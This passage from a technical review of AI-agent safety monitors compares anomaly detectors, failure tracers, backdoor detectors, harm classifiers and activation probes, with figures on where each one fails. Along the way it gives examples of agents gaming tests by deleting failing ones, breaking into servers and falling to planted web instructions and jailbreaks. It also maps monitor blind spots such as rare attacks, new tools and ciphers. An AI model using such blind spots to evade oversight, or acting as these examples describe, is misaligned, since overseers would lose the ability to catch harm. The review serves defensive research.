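instead of the normal density p(x). In the earlier two-number example, normal runs centre on (0,0) and the new harm on (0,4). If 1% of the training runs are examples of that harm, the learned density at its centre is about thirty times too high. That is still low enough to look suspicious, and an ideal density detector goes on catching about 96% of the harm. At 10% contamination it catches a little over 40%, with false alarms held at 5% throughout.

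Some scoring rules are far more fragile than this. If a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 has even one break-in among its examples, it will score every close copy as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven detectors on sensor data from a water-treatment plant, mixing recorded attacks into the normal training data. It measured F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Adding attacks equal to 1% of the normal data cut the F1 of a nearest-neighbour detector from 0.85 to about 0.34. A one-class support vector machine started at 0.81 and lost at most 0.07, even at 10%. A simple linear form of reconstruction error lost at most 0.05.

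Their data probably exaggerate the danger to nearest-neighbour detectors. Most of the detectors used a random split, which could put adjacent moments of the same attack in both training and test data, so many test attacks had near copies in the normal set. Contamination can do only mild damage when the data are more varied. In *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025), a spam email detector kept an AUROC above 0.95 with up to 5% contamination. Agent logs could resemble either case, but developers often run the same task many times, and an agent that cheats on a task once may cheat again in much the same way.

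*RoCA* (2025) describes three ways to limit the damage: letting some training examples fall outside the boundary, removing or down-weighting suspicious examples and retraining, and using suspected failures as negative examples. All three rely on the current detector to identify the suspicious examples. It will tend to flag rare, harmless runs and miss failures that happen often enough to look normal. Removing suspicious examples also works best when the builder knows roughly what share of the data is bad.

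Patra and Ben Taieb's own remedy is to add a term T(x)/β to the fitted detector's normality score without changing the detector itself. T(x) is outside evidence that x is normal, which might come from another detector or a specialist's knowledge, and β controls how much that evidence counts. The added term helps if the evidence is good.

### Finding the faulty step in a failed run

One-class methods can also help find which step caused a failure. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, built a method called OAT (one-class agent tracing) for this. They had the model Qwen3.5-27B attempt 203 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and it succeeded on 103. They fitted OAT to four fifths of the successful runs and used the rest to decide when to stop training and where to set a threshold. To test it, they marked the faulty steps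 by hand in 88 of the failed runs.

OAT starts by averaging the model's last-layer activations over the text of each step, then reduces them to 64 numbers. (Averaging within a step worked better than using its final token, since the error is often somewhere in the middle.) It rescales the run to last from u = 0 to u = 1 and draws a smooth curve X(u) through the step vectors. A small neural network f then moves a hidden state z along the curve:

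z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) (dX/dv) dv

OAT uses a neural controlled differential equation, whose state z starts at a point z(0) determined by the user's request. The network specifies how z changes from moment to moment in response to the run's own movement, dX/dv, so OAT can follow different routes to success rather than only one. A linear layer turns z into the expected vector ĥₜ for each step. Training makes the expected vectors match the actual ones, hₜ, on successful runs, so at test time the error ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² measures how far a step departs from the path a successful run would take.

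Yeh and colleagues compared OAT with GPT-4o and GPT-5, which read the whole run and named the likely faulty steps. They also tested OAT outside its domain, on 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of failures by teams of agents built on GPT-4o.

| Method | F1, MCP-Atlas | AUROC, MCP-Atlas | F1, Who&When | AUROC, Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 0.255 | 0.529 | 0.137 | 0.547 |
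| GPT-4o | 0.212 | 0.509 | 0.151 | 0.566 |
| GPT-5 | 0.181 | 0.515 | 0.152 | 0.584 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.411 | 0.569 | not tested | not tested |
| OAT, three highest-scoring steps | 0.420 | 0.629 | 0.225 | 0.758 |
| OAT, steps above a threshold | 0.435 | 0.629 | 0.211 | 0.758 |

OAT's best F1 is 22 points above the better of the two prompted models within its domain and 7 points above it outside. The first gap overstates OAT's advantage, because flagging every step would also beat both GPT models by a wide margin. An average failed run in MCP-Atlas has 7.3 steps, of which 1.6 are faulty, so flagging them all would give an F1 of roughly 0.35. OAT leads by 11 points on AUROC, which doesn't reward flagging more steps. The one-class support vector machine, which looks at each step in isolation, comes close to OAT on F1. Most of the F1 gain therefore comes from learning from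 successful runs, and the differential equation adds comparatively little.

The result outside the domain depended partly on adjusting the activations from the Who&When runs, before scoring, to match the variances and correlations of the training data. This required no labels, but it did require a batch of runs from the new setting, including the ones under test. When Yeh and colleagues left each tested run out of the adjustment, OAT did worse but remained competitive with GPT-5. They also added a gate to OAT that damps unfamiliar movements of the curve, which raised AUROC by 0.172 on Who&When and lowered it by 0.028 on MCP-Atlas.

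Yeh and colleagues also left out a comparison with a rule that always names the last step, though they tested one that names the first. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, that last-step rule was right 67% to 96% of the time without using anything in the runs, mainly because of how people had labelled them.

OAT takes 7 milliseconds per run on MCP-Atlas and 16 on Who&When, compared with 4 to 40 seconds for the prompted models. OAT's times exclude extracting activations, which are a by-product if the company already hosts the agent's model. Otherwise, extraction brings the total to about a second on two high-end GPUs. OAT also works, though slightly less well, on activations from a different model that reads the run afterwards, so a company that rents its agent could still use it.

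All of these tests used runs that had already failed. That makes the task much easier than detecting whether a run has failed, because there is always something to find and a false alarm wastes only a little of a debugger's time. Yeh and colleagues used a calibration method called conformal prediction to set the threshold so that about 20% of the steps in successful runs exceed it. Successful runs average about seven steps. If the steps were independent, 79% of successful runs (1 − 0.8⁷) would contain at least one flagged step. OAT as built also needs the finished run, since both the rescaling and the curve depend on later steps.

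### Noticing that a run has gone wrong

Naagarajan and Streif's activation distance addresses this harder question. Its AUROC falls from 0.787 to 0.624 on failures that leave no tool error. But most of the failures in their data are agents giving up on a task, which may look quite different from an agent breaking into a server.

Trajectory Guard, the detector that Advani built after averaging failed, reads the planned steps in order and has two training objectives. The reconstruction objective compresses the sequence into 128 numbers and tries to restore it, which teaches the network how valid plans fit together. The contrastive objective pulls the representation of a task towards its own plan and pushes it away from negatives, which are the normal plans for the other tasks in the same training batch. With 16 pairs in a batch, each task has one matching plan and 15 mismatched ones, so training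 needs no examples of failures. The contrastive objective teaches the network to spot a plan that belongs to a different task, but much less about an agent that pursues the right task by harmful means, because none of the negatives are examples of that.

Trajectory Guard had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two roughly balanced test sets of normal and spoiled runs. On validation data, it scored 0.92 with both objectives, 0.82 with the contrastive one alone and 0.75 with reconstruction alone. But Advani chose the alarm threshold using spoiled runs that GPT-5 had made in the same way as those in the test, so the detector was tuned with some information about the failures in the test. *TrajAD* (2026) goes further by using a dataset that pairs normal runs with anomalous ones, so it is a classifier despite its name.

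Advani then tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of the 184 runs in Who&When. Neither collection had any normal runs, so the false positive rate is unknown, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 5% on normal runs from its own training sources, but the outside runs came from different agents with different tools, and a detector may flag them for that reason alone.

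An experiment with LumiMAS shows that recall alone can be very misleading. Solomon and colleagues fitted their detector to a team of trip-planning agents, where it caught 95% of failures and flagged 25% of harmless runs. When they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather, recall rose to 100%, but the false positive rate rose to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised the false positive rate only to 27%.

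LumiMAS uses reconstruction error throughout. One network learns to reconstruct the 35 execution features, another learns to reconstruct embeddings of the agents' text, and a third combines the compressed versions of both. Solomon and colleagues collected over 2,000 normal runs for each application and, like Advani, used some known failures to set the threshold. Averaged over seven scenarios, the combined detector caught 77% of failures and flagged 27% of harmless runs. It took about 0.06 seconds per run, while the fastest approach based on a language model took over 8 seconds.

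Results varied widely around this average. When a web page contained planted instructions that sent agents chasing useless links, the combined detector caught 94% of the affected runs with 6% false alarms, because the wasted effort showed up in the execution features. When someone had put false documents into a database the agents consulted, it caught 61% with 65% false alarms, slightly worse than guessing. The text-reading network alone did better, catching 71% with 28% false alarms. On biased answers, a GPT-4o judge with written instructions caught 93%, compared with 65% for the combined detector, and had about a third of the false alarms. Solomon and colleagues suggest that biased and unbiased runs look alike because the bias comes from the model's own training. The judge had an advantage because its instructions listed bias as something to look for.

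Changing the agent's model can disrupt a monitor as much as adding a tool. Dubey fitted a monitor to healthy runs of one small open model and applied it to another model on matched tasks. The monitor flagged 75% of the second model's healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527. Refitting it on healthy runs from the second model raised its AUROC to 0.885.

Even that figure comes from failures that Dubey injected. On failures that arose naturally, monitors calibrated on healthy runs had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42, which means they tended to score the failures as more normal than the healthy runs. The sample was small. The monitors caught one of three fabrications and missed seven other failures in which the agent had quietly stopped early. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven.

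## Detecting unusual text and unusual internal activity

Dubey's five-line check worked because Dubey already knew what an early stop looks like. Researchers have tested detectors that use no information about harm on a larger scale with chatbots than with agents, because safe prompts are easy to collect and benchmarks of harmful text already exist. Some of these detectors analyze the text and others analyze the model's activations. A monitor could apply either kind to each step of an agent's run, so the chatbot results are a reasonable guide to how these detectors can succeed or fail with agents.

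### Judging a prompt by its neighbours

Ganguly and colleagues fitted their text detector, T3, to about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of chatbot instructions. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding, which is a point in that encoder's own space.

In each space, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just big enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the other reference prompts. It then draws a ball around every test prompt, this time just big enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the other test prompts. The balls give four features:

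| Feature | Value for a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts that lie inside the prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if the prompt's own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

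Precision and recall here do not describe a monitor's alarms. T3 computes four features in each of three spaces, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. It fits a model to the numbers from safe prompts and flags new prompts that fit the model badly. The model is either a one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture, which represents data as several overlapping clouds.

Using 12 numbers instead of a thousand avoids much of the trouble distance detectors have in high dimensions. Ganguly and colleagues also tried plain Mahalanobis distance on an embedding, and its AUROC was between 0.22 and 0.27 on four collections of harmful requests. The harmful requests scored as more typical than the safe prompts, like the bland, repetitive runs in the Gaussian example.

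The baselines were two commercial moderation services and several guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or harmful. The support vector version of T3 had a lower error rate than all of them on 8 of 12 benchmarks. Results for six of the 12 are below, measured by what Ganguly and colleagues call the false positive rate at 95% recall.

| Benchmark | Harmful text | T3 | Best guard model or service |
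|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | Hateful and offensive tweets | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comments on news sites | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails | Harmful questions | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |

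Ganguly and colleagues highlight a 37-fold improvement on OffensEval over DuoGuard, a guard model with a rate of 75.2%. The improvement over the Perspective API is 26-fold on OffensEval and threefold on Davidson.

The percentages are probably the share of harmful prompts that a system misses when it flags 5% of safe ones, although Ganguly and colleagues define them as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful ones. One test used 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, and its reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46, while no whole number out of 250 gives 4.35%. The discrepancy doesn't change which system did better, as long as they calculated every rate the same way.

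The choice of safe prompts may matter more. In an appendix, Ganguly and colleagues list hh-rlhf, a dataset of chatbot dialogues from Anthropic, as one of four sources of safe prompts. They also observe that the supposedly safe examples in hh-rlhf contain "extensive toxic content". A guard model may therefore be marked wrong for correctly flagging such text, which T3 has learned to accept.

### Style, batches and over-refusal

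In most of these tests, the safe prompts came from instruction collections and the harmful ones from somewhere else. A detector could therefore do well by distinguishing tweets from instructions, without detecting harm. The results are consistent with this. T3 does best on insulting tweets, which don't resemble chatbot requests, and badly on BeaverTails, where harmful requests are phrased as ordinary questions. It also has an error rate below 1% on text that breaks workplace rules, but that test included no harmless text from the same workplace source.

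Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on attacks disguised as study questions, along the lines of "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". T3 got an AUROC of 0.98, which they take as evidence that it can detect disguised harm. But the safe prompts again came from a general instruction collection, so the result doesn't show whether T3 responded to the harm or just the wording. Testing that would require harmless study questions written to the same template.

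They also ran a test that took both the safe and the harmful examples from hh-rlhf, labeling a reply safe if human raters preferred it and harmful if they rejected it. Every method, including the guard models, performed close to chance. This is weak evidence against T3, since a rejected reply is often just worse without being harmful.

OR-Bench is a better test. It measures over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and includes both harmless and toxic prompts. T3's error rate was 22% with the Gaussian mixture and 25% with the support vector machine, compared with 44% for DuoGuard, 53% for PolyGuard and 15% for Llama Guard 3. So T3 can separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. For this test, though, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. An operator who wanted the same result would need thousands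 of similar prompts, and the test doesn't measure how often T3 would flag such prompts if it were fitted to ordinary instructions instead.

Another problem is that T3's classification of a prompt depends on the other prompts in the test batch, because they determine the size of the prompt's own ball. In a batch full of attacks from one benchmark, an attack's nearest neighbours are other attacks, so its ball is small and contains few or no safe reference prompts, which is how T3 detects it.

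If the same attack arrives alone among safe prompts, its ball expands until it contains k safe test prompts. The reference prompts are safe too, so they are just as likely as the test prompts to lie within any given distance of the attack. With 1,000 reference prompts, 1,000 test prompts and k = 5, the ball contains about five reference prompts on average, whatever prompt is at its centre. Recall and coverage therefore have exactly the same distribution for a lone attack as for a safe prompt, so they can't help to detect it.

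When Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 without those two features, its error rate on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. An operator who expects attacks to be rare should plan for error rates closer to the higher figures. The error rate also depends on the encoder. In further tests with a 4-billion-parameter encoder, the support vector version's error rate on OffensEval was 41% instead of 2%.

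T3 at least adds little delay. Checking a chatbot's output every 20 tokens (word fragments) increased generation time by 1.5% to 6%.

### Sparse features inside the model

Chen and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, analysed activations instead of text. They partly addressed the style problem by taking some of their safe examples from the test benchmarks, including harmless text from BeaverTails and the model's refusals of HarmBench attacks. The detector therefore can't succeed just by recognising which benchmark a text came from.

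Their method starts from the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations and combines a few concepts at a time. A model knows many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and no single activation means much by itself. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It turns a list of activations a into a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs a from z:

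z = ReLU(Wa + b), trained to minimise ‖a − D(z)‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, D is a linear decoder, and the λ term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. For Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the autoencoder expands 4,096 activations into 16,384 features. A typical input activates around a hundred of them.

Chen and colleagues also rely on what they call local sparsity, which means that similar inputs mostly activate the same features. Arithmetic questions might activate one small set of features and recipes another. To measure this, they counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in the features. For Llama 3 8B, the count was 72 over all the safe data, but a median of 22 within a cluster of similar inputs. A detector that can work within a cluster therefore has far fewer dimensions to handle than the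 16,384 features suggest.

The simpler of their two detectors works like this:

1. Run about 165,000 safe inputs through the model and record its activations, at one layer, on the last token of each response.
2. Convert each list of activations into 16,384 sparse features.
3. Sort the examples into 50 to 200 clusters by similarity, and store the mean μ_c of each cluster c.
4. Count how often each feature is active in the safe data, and keep only the most frequent ones (between 25 and 400, depending on the model).
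5. For a new input, find the nearest cluster mean and add up the differences over the kept features: s = Σⱼ |zⱼ − μ_cⱼ|. Flag the input if s is above a threshold.

These steps don't require unsafe examples, but Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the number of features by AUROC, which does require them.

It's also doubtful how much of the detector's performance comes from local sparsity. Step 4 keeps the same features for every cluster. When Chen and colleagues let each cluster have its own most frequent features, which seems closer to the idea of local sparsity, average AUROC on the five larger models fell from 0.904 to 0.790. Their second detector, which learns the features for each cluster and scores inputs by reconstruction error, got 0.909. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the raw activations, without sparse features, got 0.903. The strongest evidence for selecting features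 comes from the two largest models, with 20 and 26 billion parameters, where dropping the rarer features raised AUROC by 0.12 and 0.09.

Chen and colleagues compared all of these with a supervised probe trained on labelled unsafe text. On the models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best one-class method trailed the probe by only 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught 22 to 45 percentage points less of the unsafe text. On Llama 3 8B, the one-class method had an AUROC of 0.937 and a recall of 45.7%, while the probe had an AUROC of 0.972 and a recall of 90.5%. The probe had seen the unsafe distribution in training, so these gaps measure how much worse anomaly detection does when the labels cover everything that goes wrong. The experiment doesn't show how well the probe detects kinds of unsafe text that its labels don't cover.

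### Harmless text the detector has never seen

Chen and colleagues then measured how much unfamiliar harmless text the detector flagged. They used about 10,000 everyday scenarios from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and about 44,000 examples from the part of hh-rlhf in which people ask for ordinary help. They kept the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe text.

| Model | Detector alone: AUROC | Detector alone: unfamiliar harmless text flagged | With 1% labels: AUROC | With 1% labels: unfamiliar harmless text flagged | Supervised probe: AUROC | Supervised probe: unfamiliar harmless text flagged |
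|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% | 0.986 | 0.2% | 0.977 | 7.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 73.0% | 0.973 | 1.2% | 0.981 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 15.5% | 0.978 | 1.5% | 0.967 | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 83.2% | 0.985 | 0.3% | 0.975 | 3.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 12.3% | 0.969 | 4.1% | 0.975 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 62.2% | 0.962 | 2.6% | 0.953 | 3.5% |

On its own, the detector flagged most of the unfamiliar harmless text on four of the six models. On three of them its AUROC was worse than guessing.

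New harmless text may not explain the whole collapse. The threshold depends only on familiar safe text, so adding new harmless text can't change how much unsafe text the detector catches. Yet recall at that threshold fell from 26–68% in the original comparison to 0–30% here. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues averaged three categories of unsafe text equally in the original comparison but pooled them here, which gives more weight to the largest category. This change doesn't affect the share of harmless text flagged, which is bad enough by itself.

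To repair the detector, they labelled 1% of the unsafe text and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless text, around 3,100 and 540 examples. They used these labels, along with half of the familiar safe text, to rescale the scores:

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

Each cluster c gets its own a and b, chosen by logistic regression to predict which inputs are unsafe, because a single pair for all inputs would leave the ranking unchanged. If a cluster has few labels, its a and b stay close to the values fitted on all the labels together. The rescaling works because unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text tend to fall in different clusters. On every model, between two and nine clusters held half of the unsafe text, between one and three held half of the unfamiliar harmless text, and no cluster was in both groups.

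After rescaling, the two detectors reached an AUROC between 0.962 and 0.990. Before rescaling, the simpler one scored between 0.265 and 0.750. With only about ten labels of each kind, the simpler detector scored between 0.730 and 0.892. With 1% labels, it was within about 0.01 of the supervised probe on every model and slightly ahead on four of the six. How much we can conclude about the two approaches from this comparison depends on whether the probe was also trained on some of the unfamiliar text.

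The rescaled detector is no longer a one-class detector, because it has used labels to learn where the unsafe text lies. One Llama 3 cluster contains 60,372 unsafe examples and 510 safe ones, so raising every score in that cluster does much to separate unsafe text from safe text, as a classifier would. The labelled harmless examples came from the same two collections as those in the test, and the detector could still flag most of the text in a third harmless collection. The rescaling could also hide a new kind of harm if that harm falls in a cluster whose scores were lowered because of the labels.

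The practical lesson for agent monitoring is to spend some of the labelling budget on new kinds of harmless activity. When a customer connects a new tool, labelling the first few hundred harmless runs that use it may help more than labelling the next ten thousand ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues don't recommend using an unsupervised detector on its own.

### Normal outputs for unusual reasons

An agent may report that all tests pass because it fixed the bug, or because it deleted the failing test. The report can be the same word for word, so a detector that looks for unusual text won't help. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposed flagging cases where a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual internal reason. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

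Christiano worked on the idea with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The plan is to find what normally explains the model's prediction in cases without tampering, then check whether the same explanation holds in each new case. This doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation or list the ways to fool a camera.

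The proposal needs a definition of an internal reason, which ARC has tried to give mathematically. It also shares the main weakness of anomaly detection, since a model can have an unusual reason for doing something harmless. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, lists the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour among the core problems. An agent can also cause harm for its usual reasons, for example by paying a forged invoice that it believes is real.

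### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Experimenters have mostly set the definition aside and tested whether activations, or measurements derived from them, can serve as a proxy for reasons. Working mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) deliberately trained flawed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The models learned to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names. When it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names, they learned to follow a rule of thumb that is only sometimes right.

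They fitted the detectors to trusted cases, which were easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with new names, some Alice-like and some Bob-like. The detectors had to flag the Bob cases without flagging the Alice cases, even though both were harder than any trusted case. This imitates a common situation in oversight, where people can check a model's work on easy tasks but have to trust it on hard ones.

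In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every faulty one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Using 16 names on each side fixes this. With more names, the Mahalanobis detector did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse.

Results varied enormously between tasks. These are AUROCs averaged over the detectors:

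| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

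Some of the failures come from flaws in the test. Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was nothing to detect. In the science questions, over 99% of the trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the test answers were "false", a far bigger shift than Johnston and colleagues intended. Llama did learn the faulty behaviour on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still scored close to chance. No detector worked on every task for both models.

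On modular addition, the detectors separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.878, even though Mistral hardly learned to answer Bob differently. They must have detected something other than faulty reasoning, possibly the kind of name, which the model had been trained to distinguish. Names could also explain the results on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did slightly better on those questions (0.828) than on the ones where the answers differ (0.790), which is possible whether it detects unusual reasons or unusual names.

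Among detectors fitted only to trusted cases, simple ones did about as well as elaborate ones. The best average on Llama, 0.762, came from a method that compares how crowded the activations are around a new case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the final yes or no, which is closer to identifying the reason for the answer. These estimates worked as well as activations on Mistral (0.850 against 0.846) and slightly worse on Llama (0.730 against 0.762). EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* similarly reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

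Adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the crowding method and at 0.99 with those of a method based on sparse features. The correlation with the contribution estimates was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of measurement brought no improvement.

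Johnston and colleagues compared anomaly detection with a supervised probe. They trained the probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping that it would also recognise Bob's faulty answers. On Mistral, the probe's average AUROC was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance fitted to trusted cases alone. In this test, labels for a related problem were less useful than examples of normal behaviour. But a misconception may have little in common with a faulty rule for adding numbers, and a probe trained on labels closer to the target might have done better.

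Detectors that were also given the unlabelled test cases as a group scored even higher, averaging up to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. They search for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones. As with T3's batches, this helps when anomalies are common, as they were in these tests. It would help less with a single bad run among thousands of good ones.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

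### Asking which trusted examples explain an output

A later paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), presents a method that measures whether a new output depends on the same parts of the model as trusted outputs do. The method doesn't use activations, because an attacker can craft inputs that cause harm while keeping the activations normal.

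They make many small random changes to the model's weights w. After each change, they record the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts an answer) on each trusted example zᵢ, and its loss on the answer ŷ that it originally gave to the new input x. The score is the average correlation between the two:

score(x) = averageᵢ corr_w[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

If the model solves a new sum the same way it solves the trusted sums, a change that damages one will usually damage the other, so the correlation is high. A low correlation means the trusted examples don't explain the output, so the detector flags it.

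Keenan and colleagues tested this method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. On language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor, including in models built to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. These results are far more consistent than those on quirky models, although the tasks differ. The method needs access to the model's weights and must run each new input through many altered copies of the model, so it would be better suited to rechecking suspicious runs than to screening every run.

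Backdoors may also be unusually easy for this method to detect. An attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, so the backdoor has to use directions in the weights that hardly affect normal work. Keenan and colleagues' mathematical argument for the method relies on that separation. An unforeseen agent failure needn't be separate from normal work. An agent that gets around a blocked web page by breaking into the server may be using the same persistence and coding skill that it uses to fix a stubborn bug. If so, its trusted runs would explain the break-in quite well.

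## Training a classifier on labelled failures

A monitor trained only on normal work cannot learn that breaking into a server is worse than fixing a difficult bug. Labelled examples can teach it the difference, at least for harms somebody thought to label.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Building a harm classifier takes five steps:

1. Write a list of harms to catch, and a list of harmless activities that resemble them.
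2. Collect examples of both, or have a language model write them.
3. Label each example harmful or harmless.
4. Train a model to predict the labels.
5. Calibrate the model by setting its alarm threshold on harmless data kept out of training.

The best-documented classifiers protect a chatbot rather than an agent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the AI developer Anthropic uses them to stop people from getting help with weapons from its Claude models. The classifiers have to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

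Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The instructions determine which kind of text the model writes, so nobody has to read thousands of examples to label them. The researchers then create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also have a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and add a pool of ordinary harmless requests.

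They fine-tuned small Claude models on this data and tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data. Claude blocked 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. But all the attempts were aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject that the constitution covers at length. The classifiers recognised new forms of a known harm, but the test didn't include any harms that the constitution doesn't list.

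The list of harmless activities matters as much as the list of harms. An early version of the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the harmless list, varied the data more and reset the thresholds, which cut that rate to about 1.7% for the same harms.

A developer could treat agents the same way, pairing a rule such as "uses a password that the user didn't supply" with "uses a password that the user supplied for this task". The main advantage is speed. After the Medicare breach, a developer could have written a rule, generated thousands of variations and retrained a classifier within days, without waiting for more break-ins. But to know which rule to write, the developer would still have needed the first break-in or someone who could predict it.

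### Guard models and probes

A fine-tuned guard model reads the text of a run for itself. A probe works on the activations aₜ that the agent's own model has already computed at token t, and turns them into a probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For an example with label y, which is 1 if harmful and 0 if harmless, the loss is

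L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the probe gives a harmful example a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes.

Long runs cause a difficulty here, because the label covers the whole run while the harm may take up a few steps. Suppose half of the training runs that open with ordinary web research end in a break-in. The loss above pushes the probe towards 0.5 throughout the research, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a way round this for Anthropic's successor system. They average the raw score w · a + b over 16 consecutive tokens to get z̄ₜ, then weight the loss Lₜ at each position:

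L = Σₜ ωₜ Lₜ, where ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

With τ set to 1, a passage with a score of −4 counts about one three-thousandth as much as one with a score of +4. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening of a harmful run as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless run. The averaging prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm. The weighting and the averaging each helped, and combining them helped most.

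Probes need very little computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Anthropic has tried an intermediate option, fine-tuning part of the protected model. The best method in that work adds one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that adds about 25% more computation.

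The two kinds of classifier also take different inputs: a guard model takes the agent's text, and a probe takes its activations. If an agent writes in a cipher, the text may be unintelligible to a guard model, while the activations may still reflect the meaning. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did. But a linear probe can only add up what the agent's model already represents, so it can't reason about whether a supplier on an invoice exists.

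Cunningham and colleagues compared the two on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. Their probe beat the smaller of two guard models and almost matched the larger, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The probe's scores also agreed less with a guard model's than the two guards' scores did with each other, so averaging the probe with the larger guard caught more attacks than either did alone. (Combining similar anomaly detectors had brought little benefit on the quirky models.)

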